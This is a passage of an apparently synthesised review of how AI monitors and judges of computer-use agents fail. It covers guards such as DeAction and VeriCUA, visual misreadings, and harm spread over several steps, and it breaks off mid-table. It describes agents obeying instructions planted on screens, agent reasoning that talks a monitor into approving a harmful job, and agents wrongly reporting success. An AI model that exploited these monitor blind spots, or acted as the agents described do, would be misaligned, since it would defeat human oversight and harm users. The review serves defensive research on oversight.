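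On the hard set, the model caught four times as many failures but also rejected many more successes. The average of its accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes rose by only six points. A change in strictness alone would leave this average roughly unchanged, so most of the extra catches came from answering "fail" more readily, which does not require reading the screen better. In the second of two training stages, the researchers kept the vision encoder fixed and trained mainly on failures that the model had wrongly accepted. They report that this stage changed where the model erred but not how often. Training can therefore make a lenient monitor stricter without improving its perception, but the monitor also raises more false alarms.

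### Success is not safety

The agent in the payment example might pay the right invoice and still leave "save as default" ticked. OSReward includes a small test of such cases. People rated 439 successful runs for side effects and found minor ones in 59, such as adding an item to a shopping cart and removing it later. The judges were scored on how well they matched these ratings, and a judge that rated every run alike would score 50%. GPT-5.5 scored only 58.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 only 52.9%, because judges gave nearly every run the top rating.

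The same models were right about task completion nine times in ten. They had the full list of actions, but the last five screenshots might not show a side effect from early in a run. The test covers only slight side effects because the researchers removed the one run with a lasting harmful effect. Even so, a judge's accuracy about task completion is a poor guide to whether it would notice the tick box.

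Ning and colleagues tested the monitor's job more directly. Their benchmark, MisActBench, contains 2,264 actions from 558 runs. People labelled 1,000 of these actions as misaligned. In 562 of the misaligned actions, the agent obeyed hostile instructions planted on the screen. Another 210 were harmful actions the agent took by mistake, and 228 were irrelevant to the task.

The researchers also built DeAction, a guard that checks each action before the agent carries it out. A quick check approves actions that plainly serve the user's request. For all other actions, the model assesses whether the screen contains planted instructions, what the action does, what will result, and whether that fits the user's goal. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the reported precision and recall and the number of labelled actions.

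| Model running DeAction | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 76.8% | 89.9% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 88.2% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 86.4% | 73.4% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.3% | 80.1% | 12.4% |

Two earlier guards, Task Shield and InferAct, are useful comparisons because they ran on the same models as DeAction. Task Shield breaks the request and the action into small instructions and compares them. InferAct infers the agent's apparent task and compares it with the request. On GPT-5.1 Thinking, their false-alarm rates were about 37% and 44%, against DeAction's 7%. The model and the current screenshot were the same, so much of that difference must come from how each guard used the evidence, although DeAction also presents the earlier steps differently. Recall differed much less: 73.6% for Task Shield, 70.1% for InferAct and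 76.8% for DeAction. DeAction's better procedure spared the user many interruptions but still missed almost a quarter of the misaligned actions.

A further experiment ran parts of DeAction on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, using a quarter of the benchmark. Using the smaller model for the quick check or for summarising earlier steps made almost no difference, but using it for the four-question analysis cut recall from 75.1% to 65.7% and precision from 85.4% to 76.9%. This suggests that weighing the evidence is the demanding part, although the analysis also includes reading the current screenshot, so part of the drop may be because the smaller model was worse at seeing.

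DeAction caught about 90% of the actions that followed planted instructions, 74% of the harmful mistakes and 68% of the irrelevant actions. The payment page belongs with the harmful mistakes, since no attacker is involved. But many of the mistakes in the benchmark are easy to see. Agents rarely cause harm by accident in ordinary tests, so Ning and colleagues created most of these cases by inserting unwanted actions into good runs. In one, the agent extracts the subtitles from a video as requested and then deletes the video. The proposed action includes the delete command in plain text, so the guard only has to recognise that the user didn't ask for it.

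### Errors in locating a click

The error analysis in MisActBench does contain a clearly visual mistake. An agent working in a presentation program proposed a click at pixel coordinates (339, 76). DeAction mistook the target for the "Window" menu and flagged the click as irrelevant. The target was actually the "Slide" menu, a sensible place to look. This was a false alarm, but a monitor that misidentifies the target of a click could also approve a harmful one.

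The mistake arises because the monitor must find the spot on the screenshot to know what a pair of coordinates refers to. Two neighbouring menu names may be only a few visual tokens apart. Where page structure is available, software can look up the element at those coordinates and give the monitor its name, which removes this source of error.

Ning and colleagues give one example for each stage at which DeAction can fail. In one, DeAction read the screen well enough but wrongly predicted what a toolbar click would do. They also describe cases in which it understood everything but judged relevance to the task too narrowly. Both visual and non-visual errors occur, but the paper gives no counts, so their proportions are unknown.

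DeAction's memory of earlier steps could be another source of visual errors. After each action, a model compares the screenshots from before and after it and briefly describes what changed. These summaries worked better than the raw screenshots. Each used about 41 tokens instead of more than 1,000, and the guard took 11 seconds per step instead of 18. However, writing them is much the same task as DiffSpot's, in which the best model missed about three in five small changes. The guard still sees the current screen in full, but it gets details from earlier pages only if the summaries mention them. Ning and colleagues did not measure how often summaries leave out something important.

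### When the screen is also available as text

A monitor that receives page structure has less need to make out small details. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gave guards a screenshot, an accessibility tree, the user's instruction and the proposed action, and asked them to classify the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The best guard classified 79.9% of 324 human-labelled actions correctly.

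It did much worse on actions from modified tasks. The researchers took ordinary desktop tasks and kept the instruction the same, but changed the files or settings so that an obvious way of finishing would do damage, though there was always a safe way too. For example, there might be a second, similar file that the agent must not overwrite, or an extra person who should not receive access. The hazard depends on the details of what is on the computer, as it does on the payment page.

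Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then ran an agent on 45 such tasks. Without a guard, it completed 28 safely (62.2%) and 17 unsafely (37.8%). The best guard reduced unsafe completions to 15 (33.3%) and left the number of safe ones unchanged.

DeAction did far better against planted instructions, cutting the attack success rate from 60% to 6% on 50 tasks for an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is loose because the agents, guards and tasks all differed. But a planted instruction usually stands out as something the user didn't write, whereas a file that must not be overwritten may look like any other file. Even when the guard has the file's name in text, it must still infer why the file matters.

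An accessibility tree can be incomplete, and a long one gives the model a lot to search, so the weak result on the altered tasks does not prove that poor judgement was the only cause. The result does make small print an unlikely explanation for most of the misses.

### Misses in plain text

The clearest evidence that monitors fail for non-visual reasons comes from agents that worked in a terminal, where both commands and output are text. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave nine agents 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall or deleting system logs, in an isolated test environment. A second model monitored each run and could flag it at any step.

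The monitor received only the commands in one version, and the commands plus the user's request and the agent's reasoning in the other. The table gives each monitor's recall, averaged over the nine agents.

| Monitor | Commands only | With request and reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.3% | 78.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.2% | 71.6% |

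Even when the monitors were given the harmful request, they missed between a fifth and more than a quarter of the cases, though none required them to spot a small visual detail. The same monitors flagged 83% to 100% of a second set of requests, such as one for a fake news story, where a single answer usually shows the harm. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to harm in computer work being spread over several steps, each of which is ambiguous.

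In one of their examples, a clearly legible command copies image files from one folder to another. On its own, the command looks like a backup, and the monitor let it pass. When the monitor also saw the request and reasoning, it could tell that the copy was preparation for taking the files without permission, and flagged it.

The agent's reasoning can also mislead the monitor. In a job meant to overheat a processor and force a shutdown, the monitor flagged the commands when it saw them alone, but when it also saw the reasoning, it judged the job to be a legitimate stress test. Sun and colleagues describe the same weakness. The average gain in the table doesn't contradict it, because these agents were knowingly carrying out a harmful request and their reasoning often revealed the harm. An agent that types 4800.00 by mistake doesn't know about the error, so its reasoning would sincerely describe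 the payment as correct.

Monitors' recall also rose by up to 13 points when they first described each step of the run and then assessed the descriptions together. They already had the information, so the gain must come from using it better.

The study by Tian and colleagues shows that a monitor can miss a large share of harmful runs when vision plays no part, but its figures have limits. It reports no false-alarm rates, so a monitor that flagged nearly everything would score very well. The two columns of the table don't cover quite the same cases, because the commands-only version left out runs in which the agent refused at once. The monitors are old, and newer models may well do better. Recognising a malicious user's plan is also a different problem from catching an honest agent's mistake.

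### Harm that no single screen contains

A monitor can read every screen correctly and still miss the harm when each screen is harmless on its own and only the combination is harmful. SEAM, published in November 2026, studies such cases. It tested agents rather than monitors, so it gives no miss rate for monitors, but the problem has the same structure for them.

Suppose an agent shares a folder with an outside contractor, as the user asked. Twenty steps later, while tidying up, it moves the payroll file into that folder. The sharing page and the page showing the move are both correct, so a monitor that receives one screenshot at a time would have no reason to flag either. To catch the problem, the monitor must keep track of who can open the folder and connect that with the file.

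A history helps only if it contains the relevant fact. In MisActBench, DeAction did worst when its history consisted of actions alone, better with earlier screenshots and best with written summaries. But no one can know at step 5 which details will matter at step 25, so a summary may omit one that does. For example, it might read "The agent shared the folder" and leave out the contractor's name. If that name is what makes a later step unsafe, it won't be in the summary or on the screen when the monitor needs it.

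Long runs cause similar trouble for trajectory judges. Sun and colleagues also tested judges on OSWorld, an established set of desktop tasks, and compared their verdicts with those of the benchmark's checking programs. In runs of more than 16 steps, agreement fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed runs that the judges accepted rose from 20% to 37%. The researchers attribute this to the judges seeing only the last five screenshots, which can't confirm that a long task is complete.

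### What share of the misses is visual

Wang and colleagues come closest to breaking down the judges' own errors. For each phone run that at least four of five judging methods got wrong, they read the judges' explanations and assigned a cause. Two people independently classified a sample of 30 runs and agreed on 29.

With Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78 such runs, and in 71 of them the judges accepted a failure. In 27 of those 71, they overlooked a condition in the request, such as the requirement that a car park be the nearest one. In another 27 they accepted a partial result, and in 17 they relied on a screen that looked right without checking the answer on it. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, and the judges were too strict in 30 of them. The most common cause, with 12 cases, was giving too much weight to the final screenshot and missing evidence from earlier in the run. In seven cases,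 the screenshots did not show the change that proved success.

These causes describe how a judge went wrong, not what it perceived. Nearly all of them look like failures to use evidence, but some could include errors in seeing it. An overlooked condition, for example, could mean that the judge ignored the word "nearest", or that it compared two distances on the screen and misread one. A judge that accepts a screen because it looks right may have failed to check the answer, or may have checked it and seen what it expected, as models did with the five-legged animals in VLMBias.

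None of these studies reports how large the decisive detail was in the image the model received. Researchers therefore can't check whether misses became more common as details shrank towards the size of a single visual token, or soundly estimate what percentage of misses were visual failures. The terminal results show that poor judgement alone can cause many misses, and the blurred phone screenshots show that poor images cause some additional ones.

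The share of monitor errors that are visual also depends on the kinds of agent failure in these benchmarks. In OSReward, 86% of the failed runs involved a planning or reasoning error, and many of the harmful actions in MisActBench are whole commands, such as deleting a file. A monitor can catch most of these without reading small details. Visual errors probably make up a larger share when a payment is wrong by one digit or one letter, as the perception failures on OSReward's hard set suggest. The finding that judges mostly misuse what they see is therefore better supported for agents' failures in general than for the small details that matter on the payment page.

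## The case for checking the machine's records as well as its screen

According to a fourth view, a monitor shouldn't rely on pixels alone for any detail that a file, database, log or page structure records exactly. A monitor that reads an amount from a screenshot, for example, may misread it, even though the browser already holds that amount as exact text.

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenComputer* that a judge of finished desktop tasks may accept a result that looks plausible on screen but is wrong, because many conditions for success are hidden in an application's internal state. For 33 applications, their system generates small programs that read this state directly, for example from saved files or the application's database. The programs' verdicts matched human verdicts more closely than a language model judge's did, especially where success depended on fine details. Extending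 the argument to a monitor that must decide before a click is an inference.

### Inspecting the machine after a run

VeriCUA, the after-the-fact verifier that Sun and colleagues presented in October 2026, first finds out which applications, folders and databases are on the machine. It then turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements and checks each one against the stored data or the current screen. It is restricted to read-only commands.

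On a live machine, VeriCUA counts a requirement as met if a reading of stored data confirms it, and as unmet if two separate checks refute it. The agent's claim to have finished can prompt a check but can't decide its result. If the evidence is insufficient, VeriCUA abstains.

The table compares it with a screenshot judge on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). Both ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

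| Tasks | Judge | Agreed with official result | Failed runs accepted | Runs decided |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot judge | 78.4% | 15.4% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 90.5% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Screenshot judge | 73.4% | 27.9% | 100% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 79.5% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | Screenshot judge | 71.6% | 24.8% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 86.4% | 5.4% | 70% |

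The comparison favours VeriCUA in three ways. The screenshot judge received only the instruction and the final screenshot, and output a one-word answer. Abstentions count as "fail", so abstaining never counts as accepting a failed run. The official results come from programs that inspect the machine, which helps any verifier with similar access.

A fairer test compares the same verifier with and without access to stored data. On AndroidWorld, when VeriCUA could inspect only the interface, it decided only 45% of runs and agreed with the official result on 77.0%. When it could also read files and databases, it decided 82% and agreed on 90.5%. It accepted three failed runs in each version. The records therefore helped mainly by letting VeriCUA decide runs that it couldn't decide from the screen alone, and there is little sign that they corrected misread screens.

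In one AndroidWorld task, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. The screenshot judge accepted the run. VeriCUA checked the phone's media store, found the extra clips and rejected the run. The test system had saved the state of the phone's storage beforehand, so VeriCUA could identify the new clips. A sharper final screenshot would not have helped if that screen didn't show how many clips existed. Similarly, an agent that paid the same invoice twice could end on an ordinary confirmation page while the bank's records showed two payments.

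Checking the screen still helped. On a harder selection of AndroidWorld runs, adding a pass over screenshots and image files raised agreement to 87%, a larger gain than from another pass over the records. On recorded web tasks, Sun and colleagues varied whether VeriCUA received screenshots, accessibility trees or both. With screenshots alone, VeriCUA could settle 33% of runs from the evidence. Adding the trees raised this to 75% and left overall accuracy at 80.0%. With the trees alone, it could settle 85%, but accuracy fell to 76.7%.

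VeriCUA is too slow to check every click. It took about 97 seconds and 39,000 tokens per run on AndroidWorld, and Sun and colleagues recommend it for filtering training data rather than for interactive use. Looking up one field in a page's structure should be far quicker, so a monitor could still check the machine's records without running the full VeriCUA procedure.

### Knowing which records to read

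A verifier with full access to a machine still has to work out what problems to check for. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SCOUT* by asking whether a finished run had been unsafe, which is closer to the monitor's task. In their example, a screenshot shows a command to change a file's permissions but not whether the change took effect, which a verifier can find out by querying the machine.

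Yet two existing verifiers with such access, IRA and VAGEN, did much worse than a judge that simply received every screenshot. All the verifiers in the table ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The F1 scores measure how well each verifier detected unsafe runs.

| Verifier | Could inspect the machine | F1, AutoElicit-Bench | Accuracy, OS-Blind |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ZeroGUI (all screenshots) | No | 69.1 | 70.0% |
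| IRA | Yes | 38.9 | 43.6% |
| VAGEN | Yes | 29.4 | 39.2% |
| SCOUT | Yes | 75.4 | 76.4% |

SCOUT, the researchers' own system, begins with a separate request in which the model has no tools. The model reads the instruction, the first screenshot and the list of actions, but not the agent's reasoning, and writes down what could be unsafe about this task. It then investigates. Without this separate request, SCOUT's F1 fell to 53.1, even though the model was still told to list risks.

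The verifiers that inspected the machine each judged a different set of runs, so SCOUT's six-point lead over ZeroGUI is less certain than its much larger leads over IRA and VAGEN. Those two were originally designed to check whether a task was complete, and Chen and colleagues adapted them to check safety.

Even with access to the page's structure, a monitor that never considers saved payees has no reason to flag the ticked box on the payment page. A list of risks written for payments might well include "changes the customer's default payee".

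Records also differ in what they show. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of an agent that exports a workbook as a PDF. The action log proves that the agent issued the export command, and a directory listing proves that a file exists, but only opening the PDF shows whether its contents match the workbook. For the payment, a keystroke log would show what the agent typed, and the page structure would show what the form contains, but only the bank's records would show what the bank paid.

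### Searching a long recording

Often the only record left is the recording of the run itself. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do better when they can search that recording. People recorded themselves doing desktop tasks, with a median of 121 steps. The instructions came in closely related pairs, so the researchers could create a failure by matching a recording with the other instruction in its pair. The work in such a recording looks finished and competent but doesn't satisfy the request. In one case, the instruction calls for a triangle in a logo, and the recording shows somebody drawing, recolouring and exporting a pentagon.

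The benchmark has 1,373 of these combinations. The table gives results on the 528 hardest. Each score is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Whole recording in one request | Searching with tools |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% |
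| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |

Searching helped GPT-5.5 a great deal and made both Qwen models worse. But some of GPT-5.5's gain may have come from sharper pictures. To fit a whole recording into one request, the researchers shrank each screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels, which would leave a 24-pixel tick box on a 1920-pixel-wide screen about 6 pixels wide. A judge with tools could instead open screenshots one at a time, and GPT-5.5 opened about 12 per run.

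Judges with tools were poor at recognising side effects. When the person had done the task but also something harmful or costly, GPT-5.5 rejected the run and correctly named the problem in 24.1% of cases. No other model exceeded 12.1%. These figures understate how many such runs the judges rejected, since a rejection for the wrong reason didn't count. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted one run in which an update had gone to an all-staff channel, which the instruction had not asked for.

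The action log could not replace the screenshots. When Lù and colleagues removed the screenshots and kept the instruction and the action log, accuracy in one test was only 57.7%. The benchmark contains no files or application data, so it can't measure how much those would have helped.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that better use of screenshots can achieve much of what VeriCUA gets from machine access. Its verifier scores every screenshot for relevance to each requirement, examines the most relevant ones, and gives them precedence over the agent's claims. It accepted 1% of failed runs in a set of 140 web tasks and 8% in a set of 106, while an earlier judge using the same model, GPT-5.2, accepted 7% and 26%. But the new verifier also rejected nearly a third of the successful runs.

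However, the people who labelled those runs also worked from the recordings. If a shop's website had displayed the right order but stored the wrong one, both the labellers and the verifier would have missed the error, and the verifier's verdict would have been counted as correct. The study shows that a judge can get very good at catching failures visible in screenshots, but it does not show that a judge can catch failures visible only in a database.

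### Checking the click and the reason separately

A monitor can also combine two kinds of evidence without access to any stored data. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that runs outside the agent before each click. One half crops the screenshot around the click and compares the crop with example pictures of permitted and restricted buttons. The other half compares the agent's stated reason with written examples of acceptable and dangerous intentions. The check blocks the click if either half finds a problem. It takes about 14 milliseconds because it uses small models that measure similarity and don't generate text. *OS-Sentinel* (2025) has a strict mode that similarly reports a problem if either fixed rules or a VLM's judgement of each step finds one.

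Liu and colleagues tested the check on 260 screenshots of professional software, each with one correct click and three clicks on the wrong element. The picture half alone caught 83.1% of the wrong clicks and blocked 11.2% of the correct ones. When the text half could also block clicks, the check caught 87.4% of the wrong clicks without blocking any more of the correct ones.

In a smaller test of 20 cases, the buttons looked the same whether the action was harmful or not, as a "Send" button does. The picture half caught none of the harmful actions and the text half caught all of them, again without false alarms. A rule that required both halves to flag an action would have caught none. The test was easy for the text half, though, because the stated reasons described the harm openly.

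This check would allow the faulty payment. The crop would show an ordinary "Pay now" button, and the stated reason, to pay an invoice, would be true. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect harm in typed text and that its remaining visual errors are concentrated on small icons. It could stop an agent that clicked "Delete payee" by mistake, but another check would have to compare the form with the invoice.

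### When the structure is wrong

The main objection to relying on page structure is that it can be wrong, and a model may then follow it despite having read the screen correctly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured this in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (July 2026), using 735 test questions from web pages, phone screens and desktop programs. A typical question asks for the text on a particular control. The screenshot shows one answer and the page structure another, and the correct answer is always the one on the screen.

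The researchers first gave each model the screenshot alone, to find out whether it could see the answer. They then gave it the screenshot together with the conflicting structure. Their main measure is the perception-fusion gap (PFG):

PFG = *k* / *n*

Here *n* is the number of probes that the model answers correctly from the screenshot alone, and *k* is how many of those *n* it answers with the structure's value when given both the screenshot and the structure. Suppose a monitor checks 100 payment pages whose structure gives the wrong amount. It reads 90 amounts correctly from the screenshot alone, but given both sources, it reports the structure's amount on 45 of those 90 pages. The gap is 45/90, or 0.5. The ten pages it misread from the screenshot alone don't count, because the measure is meant to exclude visual failures.

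| Model | Correct from screenshot alone | Perception-fusion gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.85 | 0.71 |

These results come from 120 probes about text on web pages. Two people who saw the same kind of material, with both screenshot and structure, followed the structure only about 3% of the time. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had a much larger gap than the 7-billion-parameter one, so making the model larger evidently doesn't solve the problem by itself.

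In those 120 probes, the researchers had edited the structure themselves. To test mismatches that arise naturally, they saved the structure of live web pages, waited briefly and then took the screenshot. Tickers, clocks and counters had changed by then. On 42 such probes from 11 websites, four open models gave the outdated value between 38% and 88% of the time. When the structure instead held a differently worded label for the element, the models followed it at most 8% of the time. The models were therefore most easily misled by a plausible old value of the field in question, and an outdated payment amount would be such a value.

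Ignoring the structure would also be a mistake, because it helps most with details that a model can't make out, which may include a 13-pixel tick box. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the relevant part of the screenshot, two of the models fell to 54% and 59% accuracy, close to guessing between two options. Adding correct structure raised their accuracy to 95% and 100%.

### Two ways to get the amount wrong

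The monitor's reading of the screenshot and the saved page structure can each be wrong about the same field. Say the amount field on the payment page holds 4800.00. The monitor might misread the screenshot as 480.00 even though the saved structure is current. Or it might read the screenshot correctly, but the software saved the structure while the agent was still typing, when the field held only "480".

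| Fault | Read from the screenshot | Page structure | The two sources |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Misread amount | 480.00 | 4800.00 | Disagree |
| Outdated structure | 4800.00 | 480 | Disagree |
| Both at once | 480.00 | 480 | Agree, but both are wrong |

A monitor that always trusts the structure would catch the misread amount but wrongly approve the payment when the structure is outdated. One that always trusts the screen would get the second case right and the first wrong. The monitor can't tell which rule to apply, because in both cases it has only one reading of 480 and one of 4800.

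The monitor could block a payment whenever the amount it reads from either the screenshot or the page's structure differs from the invoice. This would guard against both misread screenshots and outdated structure, but it would also stop correct payments. If the monitor misreads 5% of amounts, the structure is outdated 2% of the time, and the two errors are independent, at least one reading would be wrong on about 69 of every 1,000 correct payments. The user would soon tire of the interruptions, though rechecking those pages could clear most of them. Both readings would fail on only about 1 in 1,000 wrong payments, but that figure could be higher if the errors are related, for example if the instruction to pay $480.00 makes the monitor more likely to read 480.00.

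A fresh check needs new evidence, because asking the same question about the same two inputs may well produce the same answer. The operator could capture the screenshot and the structure again, as close together in time as possible, and enlarge the amount field from the full-size image. Sometimes the screenshot will be the outdated source. *WaitLens* (2026) describes a tool that waits for a page to finish loading before it captures the screen, but it still did so too early in 15.64% of interactions. If the two sources still disagree after the fresh check, the monitor should pause and ask the user.

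Wei and colleagues use disagreement in a similar way when they build their checking programs. They run a program and a language model judge on the same finished task and investigate every requirement on which the two disagree. Sometimes the program is wrong, and they fix it.

The perception-fusion gap is also a reason to read the screen and the machine's records separately. A model given both at once may report the recorded value as what it saw on the screen, which would hide any disagreement between them. An operator could instead have the model transcribe the amount from the image alone, then use software to compare it with the recorded value.

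Zhang and colleagues tested several remedies on agents that choose what to click, not on monitors. Telling GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was the authoritative source cut its gap from 0.51 to 0.05 when it only had to report what the screenshot showed. A similar instruction barely changed which elements four open models clicked, because they had to pick from a list taken from the faulty structure.

Their consistency gate worked better. It crops the screenshot to the element the agent has chosen and checks whether the pixels show the intended label. If they don't, it searches the other elements on the screen for one that does. On simple web tasks with conflicting labels, it reduced the share of wrong actions from 96–100% to 56–75% and added about two model calls per action. On crowded Android screens it needed three to six calls, and at least 68% of actions were still wrong.

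A simpler version just refuses the action when the crop doesn't match. It blocked 59% to 77% of the conflicting actions on the web tasks. Refusing is the right response for a monitor, although it leaves an agent's task unfinished. False alarms are again a problem. On Android screens where the structure and the pixels agreed, refusals raised the error rate to as much as 48%.

### Where there is no record to check

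Before the agent clicks "Pay now", the bank has no record of the payment, so the monitor can check only the form. Afterwards there is a record, but the bank is unlikely to open its database to a customer's monitor. VeriCUA had full administrative access to the test phone, and Sun and colleagues note that this kind of checking works only where developers can build in such access. A monitor for online banking might have to rely on the payment history page. That is another screen to read, though the page's structure may also be available.

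When it had only a recording, VeriCUA could not determine the outcome of 23% of the web runs and fell back on a single overall judgement. A monitor gets no page structure from a remote desktop that transmits only pictures, and usually gets none from a camera.

Some facts are visual, such as where text sits on a page. In one of the recorded desktop runs, VeriCUA rejected an exported file that the other judges all accepted, after a frame of the preview showed text at the top of the page instead of in the centre. Software could have worked out the text's position from the file, but the recording didn't include it, so the picture was the only evidence.

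## Whether the findings carry over to cameras on physical scenes

A camera on a worksite or factory floor usually gives a monitor only pictures, so the monitor can't check them against a file or a page's structure. The visual failures found on screens carry over to these scenes, and distance makes them worse. Much less is known about whether monitors recognise unsafe actions, as opposed to unsafe objects.

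### How distance sets an object's size

A tick box takes up the same number of pixels wherever it appears on a screen. In a camera image, an object's width in pixels depends on how far away it is:

*p* = *f* × *w* / *d*

Here *w* is the object's real width, *d* is its distance from the camera, and *f* is the focal length in pixels. A 1920 × 1080 camera with a 90-degree horizontal field of view has a focal length of 960 pixels, which is half the image width divided by the tangent of 45 degrees. In its images, a 5 cm object, such as a large bolt left on a walkway, is 960 × 0.05 / 2 = 24 pixels wide at 2 m and 4.8 pixels wide at 10 m.

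The bolt at 2 m is therefore as wide as the tick box on the payment page. The table gives both widths in tokens per object, alongside the number each model needed to find simple symbols reliably in Shi and colleagues' tests.

| Model | Tokens per object at 2 m | Tokens per object at 10 m | Needed on clean pictures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
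| Gemini 4 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4, 70 tokens per image | 0.14 | 0.03 | not measured |

At 10 m, the first three models would get about a quarter of the tokens they need. By the same calculation, the bolt becomes too small for them somewhere between 2.6 and 2.8 m. The real limit is probably shorter, because a bolt on muddy ground is harder to find than a symbol on a clean background.

Cutting the image into pieces and enlarging them would not help much at 10 m, because an object under five pixels wide has almost no detail to enlarge. The operator would need a closer camera, a sensor with more pixels or a lens with a narrower view. A 30-degree lens would give GPT-6.1 enough tokens at 10 m, but the camera would cover a strip about 5 m wide instead of 20 m.

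Movement removes more detail. If a hand carries the bolt past the camera at 1 m per second, 2 m away, and each exposure lasts a fiftieth of a second, the image of the bolt blurs by about 10 pixels, or two-fifths of its width. Other objects may also hide the bolt. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Sahraoui, 2025), a review of construction research, reports that protective equipment is hard to detect because it is small and the sites are cluttered, and that labelled pictures of partly hidden objects are scarce. Lighting, weather and layout also change, so an earlier picture of the site is a much poorer guide to what is normal than an earlier screenshot of a payment page.

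### A robot that has to walk closer

*SAFARI* (Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues, 2026) measured how distance affects object detection outdoors. A four-legged robot explored a roadside, a row of storage tanks and the area around a partly collapsed building, looking for objects such as bottles, drinks cans, orange number plates and bags. It used YOLOE, a detector that outlines whatever matches a short text prompt. YOLOE doesn't answer questions in text, so the results are only indirect evidence about VLMs.

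The detector found trash cans in over 90% of video frames at distances up to 6 m, and still found some at 10 m, the farthest distance measured. It rarely found bottles or number plates beyond 3.5 m. Even at the best distance, it found bottles in only 52% of frames and number plates in 25%.

Size in the image doesn't fully explain these differences. The distances in the paper imply a focal length of about 361 pixels, so a number plate 40 cm wide would span about 41 pixels at 3.5 m, where the detector was already failing. A trash can one metre tall would span only about 36 pixels at 10 m. Kafkasyali and colleagues suggest that background, lighting and the detector's training data also matter. Results for the plates, for instance, were inconsistent between sun and shade.

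Over a whole mission, the robot found more objects than its single-frame detection rates suggest, because it saw most objects many times. It found eight of ten number plates over two missions, and 14 of 17 objects in the three missions with standard settings. At the collapsed building, where objects stood out less from the background, it found only half of them over three missions. All three false detections in the campaign occurred there, and in the standard mission the detector mistook rubble for a person.

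The most useful result for a monitor is that a report that an area is clear applies only to objects large enough for the detector to have seen. The robot treats an area as checked only if an object of a chosen size would have been visible from where it stood. With that size set to a radius of 20 cm, it found all eight objects on the road. With 120 cm, it walked 21% less and finished 23% sooner, but found only four. In both missions, it reported over 99.9% of the area as covered. Each figure comes from a single run, and other runs at the 20 cm setting found six or eight objects, so the exact difference is uncertain. A clear report from a fixed camera is limited in the same way, and an operator could state the greatest distance at which the monitor is expected to find each hazard.

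### What small VLMs retain at a distance

Vehicles often carry computers that can run only small VLMs. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested five such models, one of them in two versions. They used a driving simulator to create sets of street scenes that were identical except for one fact, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which of a truck's indicator lights was on. The object stood between 5 and 50 m from the camera. The researchers then trained linear probes to read that fact from the models' internal vectors.

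Up to 20 m, probes on the vision encoder detected almost perfectly whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel was present. From 30 m onward they did worse, although a barrel at 30 m still measured 34 by 43 pixels in the original image, more than the area of a typical visual token. Averaging the vectors from the whole image may explain part of the decline, because it diluted the signal from small objects. But the probes also did worse at long distances when applied to the vector of the last text token, which involves no such averaging.

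Finer details were lost at shorter distances. At 5 or 10 m, most of the models identified which indicator light was on, and this became readable in the middle layers of the language model. From 20 m, too little information was left. A pedestrian's walking direction was hard to read at any distance, even though it could determine whether a car needs to brake.

The models also failed to report facts that they had encoded, as other VLMs did with the legs of altered animals. At 5 m, a probe on InternVL3.5's last layer could identify almost perfectly which indicator light was on, but the model's own answers were close to guessing. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, as distinct from a perceptual failure, in which the fact can't be read from the last layer at all. A model tuned for driving and two tuned for spatial reasoning showed much the same patterns, so training for the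 domain didn't remove either problem.

The scenes were simulated, but some of the results hold for real photographs. Probes trained on the simulated images correctly detected whether a pedestrian was present in 82% to 98% of real street photographs, depending on the model. All of those pedestrians were about 5 m away, so the study doesn't show how quickly accuracy declines with distance on real roads.

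### Robots that appear to have succeeded

Developers also use VLMs to judge whether a robot has completed a task, much as a trajectory judge does for a computer-use agent. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. Each model received the instruction and the recording and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. The scores below are again the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing would give 0.50.

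| Model | Average over 13 sources | Deliberate grasping and placing errors | Assembly tasks |
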